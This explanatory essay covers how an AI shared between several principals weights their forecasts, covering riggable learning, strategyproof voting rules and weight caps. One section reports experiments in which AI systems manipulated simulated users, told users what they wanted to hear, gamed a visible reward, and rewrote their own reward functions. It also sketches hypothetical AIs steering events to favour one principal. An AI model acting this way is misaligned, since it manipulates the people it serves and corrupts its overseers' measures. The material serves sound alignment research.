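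A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent is finding out a fact about its environment that its actions cannot change. It is riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change the expected result, meaning the average of the candidate functions weighted by their final probabilities. An uninfluenceable process is never riggable. The theorem's AI regards its own learning process as uninfluenceable, because the imaginary coin has landed before it acts.

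Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the first answer it gets. In a version on a small grid, the money for a banker is worth 10 points, the stethoscope for a doctor is worth 1, and each move subtracts 0.1. If the agent asks neither parent, it remains evenly divided between the two careers. Armstrong and colleagues take the mother's answer as correct and compare this agent with one that pursues the career the mother would have named if asked, whether or not it asks her.

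| The parents' answers | Type of learning | Score the agent expects | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother says banker, father says doctor | riggable | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both say doctor | riggable | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| each answer is an independent coin toss | influenceable, not riggable | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| both give the same answer, banker or doctor equally likely | uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

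In the first two rows, the agent knows in advance what the parents will say. In the first row, it still goes to the mother to hear "banker", because banking becomes its sole goal only once it hears that answer. The detour loses it points whichever career is right. In the second row, it avoids both parents so that it can keep giving half its weight to the better-paid career. In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer. This process is unriggable, since the agent's choice doesn't make either career more likely, but half the time the agent still learns the wrong one.

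### Two designs that reward steering

An AI's designers could create a riggable process by having the AI score its results with whatever weights hold at the end and update those weights on overall forecasts. Suppose that in the first dispute the park is worth 10 to Alice, the field is worth 10 to Bob, and dividing the land is worth 7 to each. If Alice's weight is 51%, dividing the land scores 7 and building the park scores about 5, so an AI that uses the current weights divides the land. An AI that uses the final weights predicts that building the park would raise Alice's weight to 81%. The park would then score about 8 and dividing the land would still score 7, so this AI builds the park.

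That process is riggable, since Alice's expected share is 78% if the AI builds and 24% if it doesn't. The AI has an incentive to rig it because it scores better by satisfying one dominant principal completely than by compromising between two. Forecasts conditional on building would remove the incentive in this example, because Alice's expected share would stay at 51% either way.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies a similar problem with a single person, whose preferences change over time and are affected by what the AI does. It shows that existing alignment techniques may reward an AI for influencing the person's preferences in questionable ways.

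The second design gives the AI a world model of its own. Suppose the AI already knows that the cake is red and that it will rain tomorrow, but its weights change only when it makes an official observation. Alice gave red 90% and rain 10%, and Bob gave the reverse. Before it divides the cake, the AI can officially check either the cake's colour or the weather. It will learn nothing from either check, but checking the colour gives Alice 90% of the weight, and checking the weather gives Bob 90%. If the AI scores its options by the final weights, it prefers either check to none, because pleasing a principal with 90% of the weight scores 27 and halving the cake scores 20. It also favours the principal who is easier to please, so if a whole cake were worth 31 to Alice and 30 to Bob, it would check the colour.

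This is the same behaviour as walking over to the mother for an answer the agent already knows. The theorem rules it out by giving the AI no opinions except the principals'. Everything the AI has seen counts as an observation, so a glimpse of the red cake would have raised Alice's share at once. It is hard to meet this condition with a language model, because it learns a great deal about the world in training, before any principal has stated a prior. It would have to ignore most of what it knows when choosing tests, or its choice would favour one of the principals.

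*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) compares several earlier proposals for removing such incentives. In one, the agent judges future states with a frozen copy of its current reward function. An AI that did this with its weights would have no reason to rig them. But if it also used its own world model, it might refuse to look at the cake. At equal weights, giving the whole cake to either principal scores 15 and halving it scores 20. If the AI knows that seeing the colour will lead it to give the whole cake to one principal, it scores higher by not looking and halving the cake.

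Armstrong and colleagues prefer to base learning on what would have happened without the agent. They imagine telling an agent to maximise a reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write the message itself. If the instruction instead refers to what would have been in the envelope had nobody turned the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing a different message. For the park, this would mean judging Alice and Bob on whether the city would have had a park without the AI. This approach could not settle disagreements about the effects of the AI's own actions.

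They also warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. A shared AI will probably have such a process, because its principals will want to correct mistakes and revise their forecasts. Critch and Russell leave the case where principals keep some control over the AI to future work.

### Experiments on learners that change their surroundings

No published experiment appears to test whether an AI steers events when its principals' weights depend on their forecasts. The FrozenLake study by Desai and colleagues comes closest, because the agent's moves produced the evidence that changed the weights. But a move was as likely to slip on one part of the ice as on another, so the agent had little control over what evidence it produced. The agent also planned for the mixture problem, which gave it no reason to favour either principal.

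The remaining evidence comes from learners that score better when the world becomes easier to predict or the people who rate them become easier to please. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two small tests of such learners. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less on the next step and is easier to predict. In the other, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. An agent that cares only about its present reward should always defect, although cooperating would improve its next reward.

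Programs passed both tests after ordinary training, but often failed when the researchers trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Selection tended to keep copies that happened to make their own future easier, because they got better results later. Failures also occurred without selection. In three of five runs, an agent trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time even though it was set to ignore future rewards.

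The same selection made a simulated news recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only in programs with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't learn the strategy. Krueger and colleagues then tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the two small tests but not in the recommender. A year later, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) showed that a Q-learning recommender could also learn to shift simulated users' preferences.

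These are toy environments, deliberately built to include an opportunity for influence. They still matter for a shared AI because the same objective produced different behaviour under different training methods. Developers could write the theorem's formula into an AI and then undo its effect by keeping whichever version of the AI left the principals most satisfied.

Language models learn to influence people's choices too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. Some users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and those who went ahead tended to give better ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It was changing an event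 to improve its later score, much like the AI that builds the park.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the link between harmful acts and better ratings was unrealistic. But in another setting, where only 2% of users could be manipulated, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Extra safety training and filtering out bad conversations helped only partly, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained models on feedback from real users and compared versions in live tests. Positive feedback rose significantly, but the training created ways to game that feedback.

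In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained a language model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which the forum had already voted on whether the poster was at fault. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of training users who wanted this validation, the share of at-fault posters whom the model told they were not in the wrong rose by three to four percentage points. The model treated posters who asked for an honest answer almost the same way.

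When the users stated their goals during training, the model instead told validation-seekers what they wanted to hear at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Neither case is steering, because the training changed the model and not the users. But the results show that training on satisfaction can shift a model towards the people who are easiest to please, as the final-weights design does. Ordinary tests can miss this shift; Zhang and colleagues found no clear change on standard benchmarks of flattery and empathy.

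An AI could also change what it observes instead of changing the events themselves. In the Tomato Watering task, an agent can water tomatoes or step on a square that makes all of them look watered. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version to several language models without explaining the goal. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden one, which counted only real watering. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini's gap may come partly from not knowing the goal, since stating the goal considerably improved another model's hidden score in a different task. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on other tasks, rewarding the visible score raised it without improving the hidden one. A shared AI could do the equivalent by shining a red lamp on the cake, which would make it look red whatever its actual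 colour.

The most direct method would be to rewrite the weights. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without having been trained to. After this artificial training, the models did so less than 1% of the time in new environments, but further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour.

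## What has to be given up to remove the incentives

A rule can guarantee honest reports if the principals give up some of the plans they might want, and in the cake example the price can be low. Nothing similar works against steering, because any rule that gives Alice more after a red cake also gives her a reason to make the cake red. Fixed weights remove that reason, but they also rule out the bet that raises each principal's expected utility from 20 to 27. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether that gain should count. (Figures without a named source are again original calculations.)

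### Beliefs that look like stakes

The AI's objective multiplies a principal's probability for an observation by the utility the principal expects after it. Doubling the probability therefore has the same effect on the AI's decisions as doubling the utility. Suppose Alice thinks red and green are equally likely, but a whole cake is worth 54 to her if it is red and 6 if it is green. Half a cake is worth two-thirds as much as a whole one of the same colour. She expects 27 from the bet and 20 from halving, the same as when she was 90% sure of red and any whole cake was worth 30. She would also rank every other plan the same way, so her choices do not show whether she thinks red is more likely or values red cake more.

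Proper scoring rules have the same problem, as in the earlier lottery where a green cake was worth more to Alice than a red one. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of rain and values influence over the robot five times as much if it rains. Under the log score, she weights her score after rain by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and her score after dry weather by 0.7, so her best report is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.7), or about 68%. Someone who believed the chance of rain was 68% and valued influence equally whether or not it rained would report the same number.

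This is harmless if the robot uses the number only to decide how much weight Alice should have after rain, since she wants more influence then. But the robot also uses it to plan. Suppose an umbrella costs 1 and saves her 2 if it rains. At a 30% chance of rain, it saves 0.6 on average and isn't worth buying. At 68%, it saves 1.36, so the robot buys it.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, set out when this problem arises for an expert paid in money, using an argument Kadane first made with Robert Winkler. They consider lotteries, scoring rules, and promissory notes that pay out if an event happens. If every extra dollar is worth the same to the expert, all three methods reveal her true probability. If extra dollars matter less as she gets richer but she has no other stake in the event, the lottery still works, while the other two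 methods become accurate only as the payments shrink towards zero. If she also has such a stake, all three can fail. For example, a farmer who would lose his crop in a drought needs money more if one happens, so he gains by overstating its probability.

Later work found ways around the problem raised in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1996) in some settings. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) presented an experimental design for people who value the same reward differently in different situations. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) offered two kinds of procedure for people with hidden stakes. One relies on a person's utility having a limit, and the other infers the stake from the person's earlier choices. The second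 may work less well on a state than on a volunteer in an experiment, because principals who knew that the AI would study their earlier choices could adapt those choices.

### Rules under which nobody gains by lying

Instead of scoring forecasts, a designer could look for a rule under which no principal can gain by lying about their beliefs or values. Bahel and Sprumont's *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* (2020) identifies all such rules that also meet one mild requirement.

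In this setting, a plan assigns an outcome, such as a red or a green cake, to every possible state of the world. Each principal reports a probability for every state and a value for every outcome, and a rule uses these reports to pick a plan. There are at least three outcomes, and no principal is indifferent between any two plans. A rule is strategyproof if no principal can do better by lying, whatever the others report. It is unanimous if it picks a plan whenever all principals rank that plan first.

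If all plans are feasible, a rule with both properties must choose some principal's favourite outcome in every state. The principals' beliefs can affect whose favourite it chooses only in limited ways. The rule divides the states into groups and treats each group in one of three ways. It can assign the states to principals in advance. It can let one principal pick the event she thinks most likely from a fixed menu and give the remaining states to a second principal. Or it can divide the states between two principals and swap their shares if each reports that the other's share is more likely.

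Beliefs have even less effect if different states allow different outcomes, because the rule can then use a menu or a swap only among states that allow exactly the same outcomes. If green cakes were too crumbly to halve, Alice and Bob couldn't trade red for green. Principals may well disagree most about states that leave an AI with very different options, such as war and peace.

### Why such a rule cannot choose a compromise

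The three outcomes are A (all to Alice), H (half to each) and B (all to Bob). Alice ranks them A, H, B and Bob ranks them B, H, A. The proof in Bahel and Sprumont's *Online Appendix* relies on two facts about strategyproof rules.

First, only the order of a principal's ranking matters, not the strength of her preferences. Suppose the rule switched from one plan to another when Alice's value for halving rose, even though its place in her order stayed the same. At the switching point, she would be indifferent between the two plans. With slightly different beliefs and a value just below that point, she would prefer the new plan while the rule still gave her the old one, so she would gain by exaggerating how much she values halving.

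The second fact is that if a principal swaps two neighbouring outcomes in her order, the rule must still choose every other outcome in the same states as before. Since only the order matters, we can suppose that she is almost indifferent between the two. If the swap changed the states in which she got any other outcome, one of the two orders would give her a better plan, and she would report that order whether or not it was true.

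The proof for Alice and Bob starts with three cases in which at least one of them has a different order.

| Alice's order | Bob's order | Why the rule never halves the cake |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, H | B, A, H | If Bob swapped A and B, both would rank A first, so the rule would always choose A. His swap cannot affect H. |
| A, H, B | B, A, H | The same argument applies. |
| A, B, H | B, H, A | If Alice swapped A and B, both would rank B first, so the rule would always choose B. Her swap cannot affect H. |

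In all three cases the rule chooses only A and B, and it must choose them in the same states, because moving from the top row to either of the others leaves the states for one of them unchanged. Alice's and Bob's real orders differ from the bottom row only because Alice has swapped B and H, which can't affect where the rule chooses A. They differ from the middle row only because Bob has swapped A and H, which can't affect where it chooses B. So the rule still chooses A and B in all the same states, and never chooses H.

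The value of the compromise makes no difference. In an example from *Strategyproof Choice of Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2017), the earlier version of the paper, two people each value a compromise at 0.99, their own favourite at 1 and the other's favourite at 0, but the rule cannot choose the compromise in any state. A rule with both properties will therefore sometimes choose a plan that is not ex ante Pareto optimal, unless it makes one principal a dictator.

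### An honest rule for the cake

The robot could offer Alice and Bob a swap. It provisionally assigns green cakes to Alice and red ones to Bob, and exchanges the colours if both say they would gain. With their original 90% beliefs, they swap and each expects 27. Neither has a reason to lie, because a report can only allow or block the swap. They therefore keep the whole gain from the bet and avoid the prisoner's dilemma that arises under the likelihood rule.

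They lose the option of halving. If each were only 60% sure of their own colour, they would still swap and expect 18 each, although halving would give each of them 20. If both were 90% sure of red, they wouldn't swap, and Alice would expect 3 and Bob 27. Tossing a coin for the starting colours would give each 15 on average.

But the theorem covers rules that can handle any preferences, including Alice wanting Bob to have the cake. In the example, each of them always wants cake for themselves. They never share a favourite plan, so the unanimity condition never applies, and the proof fails here because it relies on cases in which both rank the same outcome first. Bahel and Sprumont leave restricted preferences like these as an open problem.

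With this freedom, the robot can halve the cake unless both principals ask for the bet. Alice will ask only if she is more than two-thirds sure of red, and Bob only if he is more than two-thirds sure of green. Neither gains by lying. Each expects 27 when both are 90% sure of their own colour, and 20 when both are 60% sure or when they agree on the colour. Bahel and Sprumont describe similar rules, in which people vote between two plans fixed in advance, and note that these rules are strategyproof.

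Somebody has to choose the bet without using the principals' reports, so it may not suit their beliefs. Suppose Alice is 90% sure of red but Bob is only 60% sure of green. Bob refuses the bet because it is worth only 18 to him, and each gets 20 instead. Both would do better if the robot tossed a coin between the bet and a plan that halves a red cake and gives a green one to Bob. Alice would expect 22.5 and Bob 22. But if the robot designed the bet after hearing their beliefs, they would again have a reason to misreport them. An AI that makes thousands of different decisions would need a suitable bet for each one. An opt-in rule also doesn't prevent steering once both have agreed to the bet.

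### Treating the principals alike

The swap rule needs someone to decide which colour Alice starts with. Bahel (2024), in *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, considers rules under which it doesn't matter who submitted which report. By the earlier theorem, no such rule can be both strategyproof and unanimous, so he weakens unanimity. His version covers only plans that give, in each state, an outcome the rule sometimes chooses in that state. If everyone has the same favourite among those plans, the rule must choose it.

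Every rule that remains breaks down into parts, and in each part it either always chooses the same outcome or decides between two outcomes named in advance. In one of Bahel's examples, ten friends choose between the beach and an amusement park for a day that may be sunny or cloudy. If at least seven prefer the beach, they go there in either weather, and if at most three do, they go to the park. If four to six do, they use their beliefs about the weather to vote on whether to go to the beach if it is cloudy and the park if it is sunny, or the other way round. Under another kind of rule, anyone who is alone in preferring an outcome names the weather she thinks most likely and gets her choice if that weather occurs.

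Alice and Bob can still make their bet under an anonymous rule. The two named outcomes would be giving everything to Alice and giving everything to Bob, and the robot would trade colours only if both wanted to. But the robot could not offer an even split as a third outcome. Principals who had bargained for unequal starting weights would also have to give them up.

The standard in these results is high, because honesty must be each principal's best choice whatever the others report. Bahel notes that rules linking many decisions can make honesty optimal in a weaker sense, but the designer then needs statistical information about the principals' preferences.

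### What fixed weights do and do not fix

With fixed equal weights, Alice gains nothing by misreporting the chance of red or by icing the cake. But she can still gain from false warnings about a kitchen fire, because the robot still uses her stated beliefs to judge her prospects. Suppose she claims that halving the cake or giving it to Bob carries a 2% risk of a fire, which would again be worth −1,000 to her. Halving now scores 10, giving Bob everything scores 5 and giving her everything scores 15. She gets the whole cake, so nobody tests her claim. A designer who fixes the weights still needs a way to check forecasts about the AI's actions.

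### Whether the gain from betting is real

Alice and Bob both want the bet, but for incompatible reasons. Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, and argues that it gives an outsider no reason to act. In his example, an international organisation has offered to build a bridge between a poor country and a rich neighbour, and everyone in the poor country wants it. Some expect it to end their traditional way of life, which they would welcome. The others want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience.

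He argues that a preference is not a reason in itself, so the organisation has to look at people's reasons, and these conflict. They don't settle whether it should build the bridge, but he does not conclude that it should refuse. People's reasons would also fail to settle the robot's bet.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turn a similar objection into a test. They see nothing wrong with two people trading an apple for a banana because their tastes differ, since tastes cannot be mistaken. But if two people bet on whether the price of oil will exceed $100 because one thinks the chance is two-thirds and the other thinks it is one-third, they can't both be right. Under their test, a new plan counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it and there is some single set of probabilities under which they would all still prefer it.

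The bet on the cake fails because Alice gains only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Bob only if it is below one-third. Other trades between people who disagree can pass. Gilboa and colleagues describe an entrepreneur who is 90% sure that her company will succeed but cannot afford the risk of failure. An investor gives it only a 30% chance but will put up the money for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on 90%, so it does not depend on their disagreement.

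By this test, the principals lose nothing from fixed weights in problems like the cake, where the AI sees the state before it acts. An AI with fixed positive weights picks the outcome with the highest weighted total of utilities in every state, so no other plan can have a higher total on average, whatever the belief. A plan that made everyone it affected better off under some shared belief would have a higher average total under that belief, so no such plan exists.

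However, the test does not require the robot to reject the bet. Halving is not an improvement on the bet either, because Alice and Bob prefer to bet. A rival criterion by Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, which Gilboa and colleagues discuss, is stricter. It adds up the principals' utilities and compares the totals under each principal's beliefs. With equal weights, the bet always totals 30 and halving totals 40, so halving is better.

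The second part of the no-betting test uses only the principals' values, so they can't manipulate it by misreporting their beliefs. But they could still manipulate it by changing the bet. For example, Alice and Bob could add a clause under which the robot buys a second cake if the first one is blue. The bet would then pass, even though neither expects a blue cake, because both would prefer it to halving the cake if they were certain of blue. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the test requires care in defining the possible states. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the test may also be too narrow for people who do not have definite probabilities.

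Hidden stakes cause a deeper problem. If Alice loves red cake, Bob loves green cake and both think the colours are equally likely, each still expects 27 from the bet and 20 from halving. The bet then passes the test, because it appeals to them on account of their tastes. The robot cannot tell this case from the original by their choices, and both principals have a reason to claim unusual tastes.

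### Why principals might insist on the bet

Critch has doubts about such bets too. In his interview with Filan, he called the theorem partly a negative result. Everyone might be excited about a plan when they sign up to it, but those with wrong beliefs could end up badly off. He sees a conflict between fairness to these people and getting everyone to cooperate in the first place.

He argues that the bets should be allowed because people compare a joint plan with what they expect without it. Suppose two states could share an AI or race to build their own, and winning the race is worth 30. If each is 75% sure of winning, each expects 22.5 from racing. Each would therefore refuse a fixed share worth 20 but accept a bet it values at 27.

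At least one state must be overconfident about the race, so its reason for refusing the fixed division is as doubtful as its reason for accepting the bet, but it might still race. Like the race, the bet would leave one winner and one loser, but it would spare both states the cost and danger of racing. The argument for betting is therefore strongest when the alternative is a conflict. If the principals would share the AI on fixed terms anyway, the bet adds only a gain that they cannot both be right to expect.

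### Sharing information first

Some disagreements disappear when people compare what they know. Mongin gives an example with an urn that contains only a few white balls. Suppose 10% are white, and Alice and Bob each draw a ball in private and put it back. They each forecast whether the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. If both drew white, each knows the number is even only if the other also drew white, so each says 10%. An AI that took these forecasts at face value would plan as if an even number were unlikely. But anyone who heard both forecasts could work out that both balls were white, so the number was certainly even.

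Alice and Bob could work it out as well if they heard each other's forecasts. One exchange is enough here, though Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of exchanges, some cases need more.

Critch told Filan that he would like the people and institutions who govern powerful AI systems to have ways of sharing information. He suggested that those who knew more at the start might get a small benefit for selling what they know. Otherwise, they may prefer to keep it to themselves. Suppose Alice has secretly seen the cake. If it is red, she gets 30 by keeping quiet and winning the bet, but only 20 if she tells Bob, because they would then have nothing to bet on. If it is green, she would lose the bet, so she tells him and gets half.

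If Bob knows she has looked, he can infer from her silence that the cake is red. Requiring principals to declare what they have inspected could therefore give them some protection, even if nobody could make them reveal what they saw. A state might still refuse, because admitting it has watched something can expose a spy. Sharing information also doesn't remove disagreements that come from different priors, or the incentives those disagreements create.

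### Capping the change in weights

Alice needs more than twice Bob's weight to get the whole cake. If they start with equal weights, the robot can therefore limit any one event to changing the ratio of their weights by a factor of slightly more than 2 and still carry out the bet. If Alice ices a green cake red, the ratio then ends up just over 4 times higher in her favour than if she had left it green, instead of 81 times. Icing it still gains her a whole cake, but gives her much less influence over later decisions.

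The difference is larger when the principals disagree more. Suppose Alice wins a bet in which she said 99% and Bob said 1%. Bob then starts winning bets in which he says 60% and she says 40%. He needs 12 wins in a row to overtake her without a cap, but only two with a cap of 2.1. A cap would also have softened the penalty in the FrozenLake experiment, where one slip reduced a principal's weight to zero.

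A low cap keeps the bet on the cake only if the principals start with nearly equal weights.

| Largest change in the ratio from one event | Effect of changing the colour | Alice's starting weights that preserve the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 4.4-fold | 49% to 51% |
| 3 | 9-fold | 40% to 60% |
| 5 | 25-fold | 29% to 71% |
| no cap | 81-fold | 18% to 82% |

More seriously, a cap makes exaggeration safer. In the earlier example, a principal with 5% of the weight believes there is a 70% chance of red, and its opponent reports 50%. If the principal is honest, its expected share after one cake is 5.7%. If it claims certainty, its expected share is 6.7% without a cap and 7.4% with a cap of 2.1. With the cap, a green cake no longer reduces its weight to zero, so claiming certainty beats honesty even over many cakes. In a typical long run, the ratio of its weight to its opponent's grows by about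 30% per cake if it claims certainty and 9% if it is honest.

The Weighted-Score Update can limit the swing without this drawback. With equal starting weights and honest 90% beliefs, a stake slightly above 5/6 is enough to preserve the bet. Changing the colour then shifts the ratio by a factor of just over 4, as it does under the lowest useful cap. An honest report still maximises a principal's expected weight after each event, but Alice, who wants cake, could still do better by understating her confidence.
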